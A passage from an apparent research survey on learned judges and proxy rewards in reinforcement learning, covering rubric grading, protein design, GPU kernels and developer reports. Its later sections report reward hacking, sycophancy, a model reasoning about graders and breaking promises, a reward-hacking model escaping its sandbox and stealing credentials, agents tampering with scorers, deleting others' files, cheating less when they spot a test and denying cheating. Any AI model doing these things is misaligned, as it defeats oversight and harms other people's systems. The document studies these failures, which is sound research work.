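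Plesner and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. Ministral 14B was about ten points less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, a gap similar to GPT-4o-mini's in medicine. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Ministral as the judge scored 0.02 lower on both HealthBench sets than the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which is close to the difference in the other study at the same stage.

*Checking the Checkers* provides more direct evidence that exploitation takes time. It describes experiments in which researchers deliberately gave a rubric judge one of eight biases. Policies began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely related to the task took longer to exploit. A 50-step run would have shown none of this exploitation, and a 100-step run could have missed most of it.

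Shorter runs are also at risk. *MEMENTO* (2026), which describes an agent that works through very long documents, reports frequent reward hacking in early experiments with a language-model judge. Its training setup now screens each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before the judge, Qwen3-14B, grades it. A much larger judge is used for evaluation. Because the questions have short answers, a policy can gain a lot by hedging between several possibilities.

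The rubrics also differed in that HealthBench includes criteria with negative weights, whereas all the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics were positive. An all-positive rubric penalizes a policy less for adding content. This could have made the weak judge easier to exploit, but neither study separates the effect of the rubric from that of the judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two judges, and their results suggest that closer agreement with a strong panel leads to a better policy. Plesner and colleagues tested many more judges and did not find this pattern. In finance, GPT-OSS-120B had one of the highest F1 scores of the eight judges but trained the second-worst policy, which scored 0.38 when most of the others reached 0.45 or 0.46. During that run, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 9% to 96%, so the policy may have scored poorly because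 the judge encouraged responses that were too long to finish, rather than because it graded them inaccurately.

For runs of up to about 100 steps, the evidence supports using a mid-priced open model as the judge instead of a frontier model, if the developer also evaluates the policy with other judges. It does not support using the same judge for several hundred steps without such checks. Policies can also fool a stronger judge used for evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* reports a comparison in which policies trained with non-reasoning judges hacked those judges at every size, while policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger evaluation judge.

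### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric leaves out what makes it worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel of three models compare the untrained medical policy with the one trained by the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

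The panel also rated both policies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics made this result likely because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, and under 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became almost three times as long.

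Longer responses contained more claims and therefore more false ones. For a given question, responses that met more presence criteria made more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy wrote many more sentences, but was perhaps no less reliable sentence by sentence. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining with a better-balanced rubric.

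The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained policy, because they required the judges to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A patient who wants every possibility covered might prefer the long answer. In the same comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

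Using a stronger judge still reduced the decline in overall ratings. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, according to GPT-5.4 alone. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. However, a stronger judge cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* cites a related result in which policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for policies trained on rubrics written with them.

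### Copying from retrieved documents

The same problem arises when a model answers questions from passages retrieved by a search. Developers want the answer to be faithful to the passages, and the simplest way to achieve that is to copy them.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained such models with word-overlap formulas, which are not learned and cost even less to run than a small judge. The formulas stand in for criteria that language-model judges score, such as whether the passages support the answer. The trained models copied text wholesale. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, they stated the correct answer themselves only 21% of the time, down from 51% before training. A judge without access to the correct answers would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

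A penalty for bad formatting, which developers often add to prevent gaming, increased copying. Policies trained with it had a copy rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for policies trained with only a text-cleaning step. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the comparison used six matched random seeds. Copying also interfered with evaluation, because a widely used faithfulness measure returned no score for 28–41% of the heavily copied answers. Leaving these answers out of an average can make a policy look better than it is. Copying did less harm when the policy stated its answer first, because the copied text then added clutter without displacing the answer.

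A learned checker doesn't prevent this. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the passages support a sentence, and rewarded the share of supported sentences. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of those the model writes itself, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

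Copying raises the reward whenever $s_c$ exceeds $s_a$, even if the checker is always right. In one set of human-labelled answers, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the models' own sentences but only 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% would lift the reward from 0.92 to 0.95 without making the model's own sentences any more reliable.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. All figures except length are percentages. An empty sentence is one that the question alone already supports. The second column of figures is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

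| Training | Reward | Expected answers found | Copied text | Empty sentences | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 73.5 | 6.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 60.0 | 14.7 |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 36.9 | 64.5 |

The policy trained with plain GRPO nearly maximised the reward by giving short, mostly copied answers. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as often. With the copying penalty, the policy copied less but declined to answer most questions. All three policies earned more reward than the untrained model but gave fewer of the expected answers.

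Pham and colleagues had more success when they changed what the reward counts. Their method gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question does, and that the passages support. It also computes an advantage for each sentence rather than for the whole answer, so a copied sentence gets no credit for the good sentences around it. Across four models and five collections of questions, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in the models' own sentences and 46% more supported ones. Two language-model judges rated the resulting answers about equal to the untrained model's overall, and above those from every other training method in the comparison.

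## Stand-ins for simulators and laboratory tests in science and engineering

In science and engineering, the true verifier is often a physical measurement, such as how brightly a protein glows or how long a program takes on a particular chip. Unlike a rubric score, a measurement doesn't depend on a grader's interpretation. Researchers use learned predictors in place of these measurements to train models and to guide searches. A search generates candidates, scores them and builds on the best without changing the model that proposes them.

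Much of the evidence comes from protein design, where researchers usually train a model that generates amino acid sequences instead of text. Only one of the studies below, on code for graphics processors, trains a general language model to do the design work itself.

### From the laboratory to a fast predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In *inverse folding*, the designer starts from a shape and looks for an amino-acid sequence that folds into it. The conclusive test is to make the protein in a laboratory and measure it.

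Slow computer models are the first substitute for that test. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, partly by searching databases for related sequences, and FoldX uses physics to estimate the protein's stability. Both can take minutes to hours per protein. The next substitute is a faster predictor such as ESMFold, which skips the database search.

The fast predictor's output may differ from the slow one's, both may predict the wrong shape, and a protein with the right shape may still not function as intended. *ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 experiment in which 70–80% of computationally designed proteins misfolded or were unstable.

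ProteinZero itself trains a protein model, InstructPLM, with GRPO. For each design, ESMFold predicts the shape, and the first part of the reward measures how closely it overlaps with the target. The second part estimates stability from the probabilities that the design model itself assigns to sequences. If $x$ is the target shape, $y$ the designed sequence and $y_0$ the natural one, the estimate is

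$$-k_BT\,\big[(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)) - (\log p(y_0 \mid x) - \log p(y_0))\big],$$

where $k_BT$ is 0.593 kcal/mol and lower values mean greater stability. Subtracting $\log p(y)$ removes the credit a sequence would get just for resembling proteins in general. If the design's remaining log-probability is 10 higher than the natural sequence's, the estimate is −5.93 kcal/mol.

Together, the two fast rewards made scoring 26 to 87 times faster, depending on the protein's length. A full training run took under three days on eight GPUs, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it would otherwise have taken months.

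They then evaluated the designs with predictors not used in training. For proteins of up to 150 amino acids, the success rate rose from 84.5% to 90.1% when ESMFold predicted the shapes, and from 87.0% to 91.6% when AlphaFold3 did. For longer proteins, it rose from 86.4% to 91.2% with ESMFold and from 88.4% to 92.3% with AlphaFold3. The improvement with AlphaFold3, the slower predictor, was about four fifths of that with ESMFold. FoldX, also not used in training, estimated that the designs had become more stable.

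This is fairly good evidence that the model did not simply exploit ESMFold. But ESMFold and AlphaFold3 were trained on many of the same known structures, so they may share errors, and nobody made the new proteins in a laboratory. No run used the slow predictors as the reward, so the results don't show how much more the model would have improved with them than with the fast ones.

The stability estimate is the weaker of the two rewards. Its correlation with the measured effects of 342 single mutations was 0.60–0.62, about the same as FoldX's 0.63. Training did not lower this correlation, which is reassuring because a model that scores its own designs could in principle raise the reward just by becoming more confident. However, ProteinZero redesigns whole sequences, and a test on single mutations doesn't show how accurate the estimate is for such large changes.

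Removing the KL penalty reduced the improvement for the shorter proteins by about two thirds. Both parts of the reward also ended lower without the penalty, so the likely cause is unstable training rather than exploitation of the predictors.

### Searching against a predictor

Exploiting a predictor doesn't require training. In *RosettaSearch*, Kshirsagar, Nie and colleagues (2026) had general language models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, revise protein sequences at run time. After each attempt, the model read scores from the structure predictor RosettaFold3 and a description of the problem regions, then proposed a new sequence.

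One of the scores, pLDDT, measures how confident the predictor is in its prediction. The language models found several ways to raise it without designing a better protein. They repeated short motifs that the predictor scores highly, added long runs of the amino acid alanine, and wrote sequences that were far too short or too long. When the prompt included the natural protein, they sometimes returned it unchanged.

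Kshirsagar and colleagues left the score unchanged and added warnings to the feedback, for example when more than 5% of a sequence's six-letter segments were repeats. In the full evaluation, the search started from 400 poor designs and raised the success rate 2.5-fold. The gain remained when the results were evaluated with another predictor, Chai-1. However, the warnings cover only tricks the researchers had already noticed. ProteinZero avoids part of the problem by comparing the predicted shape with the target instead of rewarding the predictor's confidence.

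Minot, Friedensohn and Weber (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design*, describe a search in which much of the effort was misdirected. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments with a fixed framework, called the scaffold, and loops that bind the target. An existing model, BoltzGen, generates the loops by gradually removing noise from a random structure. Minot and colleagues scored the unfinished designs at 6 to 12 points during generation, copied the promising ones and dropped the others, without training the model further.

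The score $s$, between 0 and 1, is the predictor ESMFold2's confidence in how the nanobody and its target fit together. Each check multiplies a design's weight by $e^{s/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is between 0.1 and 0.25. The optimum for KL-regularised training uses the same exponential reweighting, with $1/\tau$ as the optimisation strength. Small advantages add up over several checks. If designs on one scaffold score 0.05 higher than those on another at each of six checks and $\tau$ is 0.1, their relative weight grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

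In a search for nanobodies that bind the cancer-related protein PD-L1, designs on six scaffolds competed in a single pool. Designs on one scaffold had high ESMFold2 scores and made up 53% of the candidates. A second predictor, AlphaFold2-Multimer, placed the nanobodies differently on the target, and none of the designs on that scaffold passed.

The search still produced 10.8 passing designs per GPU-hour, compared with 2.2 when the researchers spread the effort evenly over the scaffolds without steering. In a separate test, steering on one good scaffold alone produced 14 to 17 per GPU-hour, so the wasted half probably lowered the yield considerably.

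Minot and colleagues also tried searching each scaffold separately and dropping the worse half after each round, based on AlphaFold2-Multimer's scores. This avoids using the whole budget on a scaffold that fails the AlphaFold2-Multimer check, but it raised the yield only 2.4- to 3.1-fold across the two targets they tested, compared with nearly fivefold for the shared pool. AlphaFold2-Multimer's scores also both guided the search and determined which designs passed, so they were no longer an independent check. No designs from either method were tested in a laboratory.

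### A stand-in refitted after every round

Structure predictors are of little use for improving an existing protein by changing a few amino acids. In *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution*, Nie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted the shapes of 100 variants of green fluorescent protein, which took about 13 hours on one GPU. The predictor's confidence scores had a correlation of at most 0.29 with brightness. At that speed, scoring one variant at each of their 15,000 training steps would take 81 days, and the scores would be a very poor reward.

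Nie and colleagues instead trained a stand-in to predict a protein's brightness directly from its sequence. In laboratory *directed evolution*, researchers mutate a protein, test the variants and repeat the process with the best ones. Nie and colleagues' system, StructEvo, trains a protein model to choose the mutations. In each round, the stand-in is trained on all the variants tested so far, and the protein model is then trained against the stand-in. The true verifier, which the field calls the *oracle*, tests the 128 new variants with the highest predicted scores, and the results are added to the stand-in's training data for the next round.

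An episode ends after three mutations, or earlier if the stand-in predicts an improvement. The policy therefore stays close to variants the oracle has already tested, where the stand-in should be most reliable. Larger changes accumulate over several rounds.

Nie and colleagues changed the source of the reward in an ablation with dim starting variants. A fitness of 1 corresponds to the brightest variant in the original laboratory dataset, and diversity is the average number of positions at which two final designs differ.

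| Reward during training | Oracle access | Mean fitness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in, refitted every round | 128 variants per round | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Oracle | Unlimited | 1.07 | 12.9 |
| Oracle | 128 variants per round | 0.41 | 16.7 |

The best 128 starting variants had a mean fitness of 0.09. Measured from that baseline, training on the stand-in achieved about 93% of the improvement that unlimited oracle access gave, despite the stand-in's errors. Training on the oracle alone with the same limited budget achieved about a third, because so few rewards gave the policy too little experience to learn from. The stand-in's main drawback was that its designs were much more alike than those from unlimited oracle access.

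The oracle in this experiment was also a computational model, because testing every variant in a laboratory would have been impossible. As with Gao and colleagues' gold model, predicting another model's output may be easier than predicting a noisy measurement, so the 0.07 loss could be larger in practice. The 0.41 figure also depends on the algorithm, and a method designed for few tests might do better without a stand-in. Refitting is a general remedy for a growing proxy gap, but every stand-in in the ablation was refitted, so the ablation doesn't measure how much refitting contributed.

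The one link to laboratory evidence is that StructEvo found a combination of three mutations that earlier experiments had shown to make the protein brighter. The oracle's scores averaged 0.91 for variants with all three mutations and 0.23 for variants with only two of them.

Another test compared the trained policy with selecting the variants that the stand-in ranked highest. Nie and colleagues considered mutations at only four positions in GB1, a protein that binds antibodies, so the stand-in could rank all 160,000 variants. Selecting the top 96 in each of three rounds gave a mean fitness of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the policy. Selecting the top variants with the better stand-in from the end of the policy's own run gave 0.45. The researchers conclude that some of the highest predictions are overestimates. The policy searches less thoroughly and so selects fewer overestimated variants,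 and its choices also provide more useful data for refitting.

### Using the stand-in only to choose what to test

*Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (Khanna-Reiter and Grimm, 2026) keeps predicted scores out of the policy's training signal. Its method, SILO, also trains a protein model in rounds and refits the stand-in each time. The policy proposes many sequences of mutations, the stand-in selects 128 of the resulting proteins, and the oracle scores them. The policy then learns to imitate the mutations that produced the proteins with the highest oracle scores.

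If the stand-in overestimates a design, it can still waste a test, but the policy never learns from the overestimate directly because it doesn't imitate designs that the oracle scores low. The stand-in still influences learning, since the policy can't imitate a good design that the stand-in never selected.

SILO uses three networks to choose which designs to test, and adds a bonus when their predictions disagree. It therefore tests some designs about which the stand-in is uncertain. The same bonus would be risky in a reward, because the policy could learn to produce designs that confuse the networks, but SILO tests each design it selects.

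On eight protein tasks, with 128 tests in each of ten rounds, SILO's best designs had a higher average fitness than those of the other methods. After correction for multiple comparisons, this advantage was statistically significant on only two tasks. The advantage in mean fitness of the top 100 designs was clearer, and was significant on four tasks. Ablations indicate that most of SILO's performance comes from how it searches for diverse candidates, and a smaller, less consistent part from imitation. Results with deliberately noisy stand-ins varied by task. All the oracles were again computational.

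### Predicting the speed of GPU programs

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. Language models can write kernels quickly, but each kernel must be compiled, have its output checked and be timed on the right hardware. One earlier search for a fast kernel used 25,600 GPU measurements.

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, asked language models to predict a GPU kernel's speed from its code. The model reads a reference kernel, a new kernel and a description of the hardware, then assigns probabilities to eight ranges of the new kernel's speed relative to the reference. As in SWE-World, the training data come from real runs, and every kernel measured during a search adds an example.

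Without special training, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B was useful for ranking. Among 480 kernels for six operations, measuring only the 5% with the highest predictions would have found a kernel with, on average, 77% of the best available speedup. Better ranking did not come with better calibration. Averaged over several measurement budgets, Gemini-3 Flash recovered the most speedup of the four models tested (93%) but had the largest calibration error (0.62), while DeepSeek-V4 recovered the least speedup (80%) and had the smallest error (0.40).

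Khan and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model, with reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the predictor, and its reward comes from real measurements. When they rewarded it only for naming the right speed range, high confidence became a less reliable sign of a small error. Adding a Brier score, which penalises squared error across all the probabilities, corrected this. A forecast that puts 90% on a wrong range and 10% on the right one is penalised 0.81, while a forecast of 60% and 40% is penalised 0.36. The Brier score reduced the calibration error by 0.106. It also raised the share of speedup recovered by 2.1 percentage points, but the untrained model's results varied by more than that between repeats.

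In the final experiment, Gemini-3 Flash proposed kernels at run time, and neither model was trained further. The ordinary search measured every proposal. The other search generated four times as many, ranked them with the trained predictor and measured only the top quarter, so both used the same number of measurements. The search with the predictor found a faster kernel on three of the six tasks and tied on one. It ended 5% and 7% behind on the other two, where the ordinary search had found nearly its best kernel within the first few steps.

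The search always measures a kernel before building on it, so a prediction that is too high wastes one measurement, and one that is too low may lose a good kernel. Neither error can make a slow kernel the winner. Ren and colleagues' agent trained on predictions about GPU code without this protection. Khan and colleagues also propose trusting confident predictions and measuring only the uncertain cases, which would save more measurements but bring back the risk of a confident mistake. They did not try this in their final search.

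### Adding a learned score to real execution

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) trains a general language model, Qwen3-32B, to translate ordinary programs into GPU code. Its system, CUDAPERF, compiles and tests every candidate and measures the speed of the correct ones. It then adds a score from a small neural network that takes eleven features of the code as input, such as its memory access pattern and the number of threads in each block. The network learned from pairs of programs for the same task, one from the fastest quarter and one from the slowest.

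The researchers also trained with each reward separately. The table gives the share of tasks solved within five attempts and the average speedup over the original program.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Learned score alone | Execution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDAPERF's own test set | 72%, 6.2× | 75%, 6.9× | 81%, 9.3× | 89%, 11.0× |
| BabelTower | 86%, 4.9× | 81%, 4.6× | 87%, 6.1× | 94%, 9.0× |
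| KernelBench | 56%, 0.5× | 76%, 3.7× | 84%, 4.3× | 93%, 6.4× |

The combination did best on all three benchmarks, as it did in Shum and colleagues' experiment with software tests. As in that experiment, every program still has to be run, and Mahmud and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The learned score did worse than execution when used alone, and on BabelTower the model performed worse than it had before training. This isn't surprising, because the network learned to rank programs by speed and has no direct information about whether they are correct. The large improvement on KernelBench is harder to explain, but the model may still have learned from real execution. In CUDAPERF, it normally reads compiler errors and test results before revising its code, and the researchers describe removing the execution reward but not this feedback.

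Unlike Shum and colleagues' combined reward, CUDAPERF's can be higher for a failing program than for a passing one. A program that fails to compile loses 3 points, and one that gives wrong results loses up to 2. The learned score has no fixed limits, so a large enough difference in that score could outweigh either penalty. The execution reward alone can also favor a failing program, since a program that fails one test in ten gets −0.2, while a correct program that runs at half the original speed gets −0.5 or lower.

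### Free and commercial chip-design tools

*SiliconGym* (2026) deals with transfer from free chip-design tools to commercial ones. The free tools stand in for the commercial ones as the verifier. They are programs rather than learned models, so they have no training data for the policy's designs to drift away from. A policy could still learn to exploit any difference between the two sets of tools.

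## What developers report from training production models

In most experiments so far, researchers trained policies of up to about 32 billion parameters for a few hundred steps. The companies that build the leading models train larger policies for longer. Some have described which rewards they used and what went wrong, but they seldom publish the comparison runs that would show what caused the problems.

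### Learned rewards at DeepSeek and other developers

DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned rewards to train *DeepSeek-R1* on mathematics, code and logic. The rules compared the final answer with a reference or ran test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this training because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline, although DeepSeek had done such retraining a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath*.

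DeepSeek-R1's developers trained a reward model for general requests because no simple rule can score how helpful a reply is. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared two replies to the same request four times, with the replies in random order. The developers kept only pairs with a clear average preference. They also made preferred and rejected replies about equally long overall, so that the reward model would be less likely to favour long replies. The reward model trained on the resulting 66,000 pairs was a substitute for DeepSeek-V3's judgment, but it was not small, since it had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1. The developers trained a second reward model to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

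Even so, the developers used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The paper's supplement shows an example where the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards all came from rules, trained for 10,400 steps.

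The 400 steps are one project's choice and not a general limit, since the safe length of a run also depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the reward model. DeepSeek's case against learned rewards in reasoning rests on observing policies hack the reward models it had, without a comparison of matched runs. A more robust checker might have resisted the hacking.

Other developers did use learned checkers for reasoning. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi k1.5, published the same month as DeepSeek-R1, describes two models that compare mathematical answers with references. In manual spot checks, the model that wrote out its reasoning was right about 98.5% of the time, compared with about 84.4% for the model that only gave a score, so Moonshot trained with the first. For Qwen3 (May 2025), Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B to score some answers against a reference. The same model accepted two thirds of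 the meaningless responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests, though with a different prompt.

For open-ended tasks, developers have moved towards judges that apply written criteria. Kimi K2 (July 2025) compares its own outputs against rubrics, and Moonshot keeps updating this judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) uses a generative judge with prompt-specific rubrics for general tasks and rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. The Qwen team's SWE-RM applies a learned reward even to software tasks that already have tests.

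### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

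The update had passed the checks OpenAI relied on. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and went ahead with the launch.

User ratings resemble a learned substitute because they are easy to collect in large numbers and usually favour better replies, but a policy can also raise them by being agreeable. The live test was a weak check on this because, like the new reward, it relied on users' immediate reactions. The expert testers were closer to a reference panel.

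The main difference is that the ratings themselves were the problem, so a model that predicted every rating perfectly would still have rewarded flattery. The new reward was also one of several, so it could do harm just by weakening the influence of the others. OpenAI didn't publish matched runs with and without the ratings, so its explanation is an informed diagnosis rather than a measured result.

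### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

A policy can learn to exploit a grader by trial and error, producing more of whatever scores well. It can also reason about what the grader probably rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

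Some of the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned about the grader and gave an even number. Across tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions.

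The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader and measured the effect. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact Python notation, while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other's stated the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

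Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the share of outputs with feature $f$ when the documents state that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and another party $D$ prefers its opposite. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. Including a second party matters because a model that learns only about the grader's preference may infer that users want the same thing. For most results, the researchers converted the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that rates near 0 or 100% remain comparable.

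They tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving breaking a promise, and less certain on two of the other evaluations.

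They then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so most of the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

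Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original. This suggests that learning to hack one kind of test can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

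The study applies to graders in general, not specifically to learned ones. Its definition includes reward models, but the synthetic documents described an automated code grader, and no experiment compared a learned grader with a fixed program. The results still matter for learned graders, because an exploit's rarity at the start of training offers less protection if the policy can infer what a flawed grader will accept.

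The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, with no parallel run using a different grader, so it is unclear which features of the reward encouraged reward-seeking. The researchers examined several other explanations for the larger gap in later checkpoints, such as better absorption of the documents or longer reasoning, and found none sufficient.

### Training on tasks that can be hacked

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came closer to a controlled comparison in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, then tested both it and the checkpoint it started from. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this without serious efforts to prevent hacking.

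The trained model learned to hack its rewards, and its behaviour became more dangerous outside training. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated workspace, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour could not earn a high reward, so ordinary alignment tests gave little warning.

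This comparison is good evidence that the additional training caused the change, but it doesn't show that reward hacking was the reason, because the trained model had also had much more reinforcement learning than the checkpoint. A second run of the same length on repaired versions of the 80 environments could separate the effect of reward hacking from that of more training. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents involving AI agents.

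The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also compares related models, using multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took these shortcuts substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model by a different process. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards came entirely from rules, so a policy can develop this tendency without a learned reward. But the two training processes differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether learned rewards would have made the problem worse.

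### How often released models cheat

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The primary source is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

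| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order among the best models means little because the uncertainty is large, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

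The benchmark defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a training reward. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The rates describe finished models, so they don't show which rewards the developers used. A lower rate could come from better graders, fewer hackable tasks, direct training against cheating, or models that are better at recognising tests.

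Some evidence supports the last explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, they suggest that a low cheating rate in a recognisable test may understate cheating elsewhere.

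Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating, such as looking up published solutions, occurred in 37.1% of successful attempts. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An earlier audit of the benchmark Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs.

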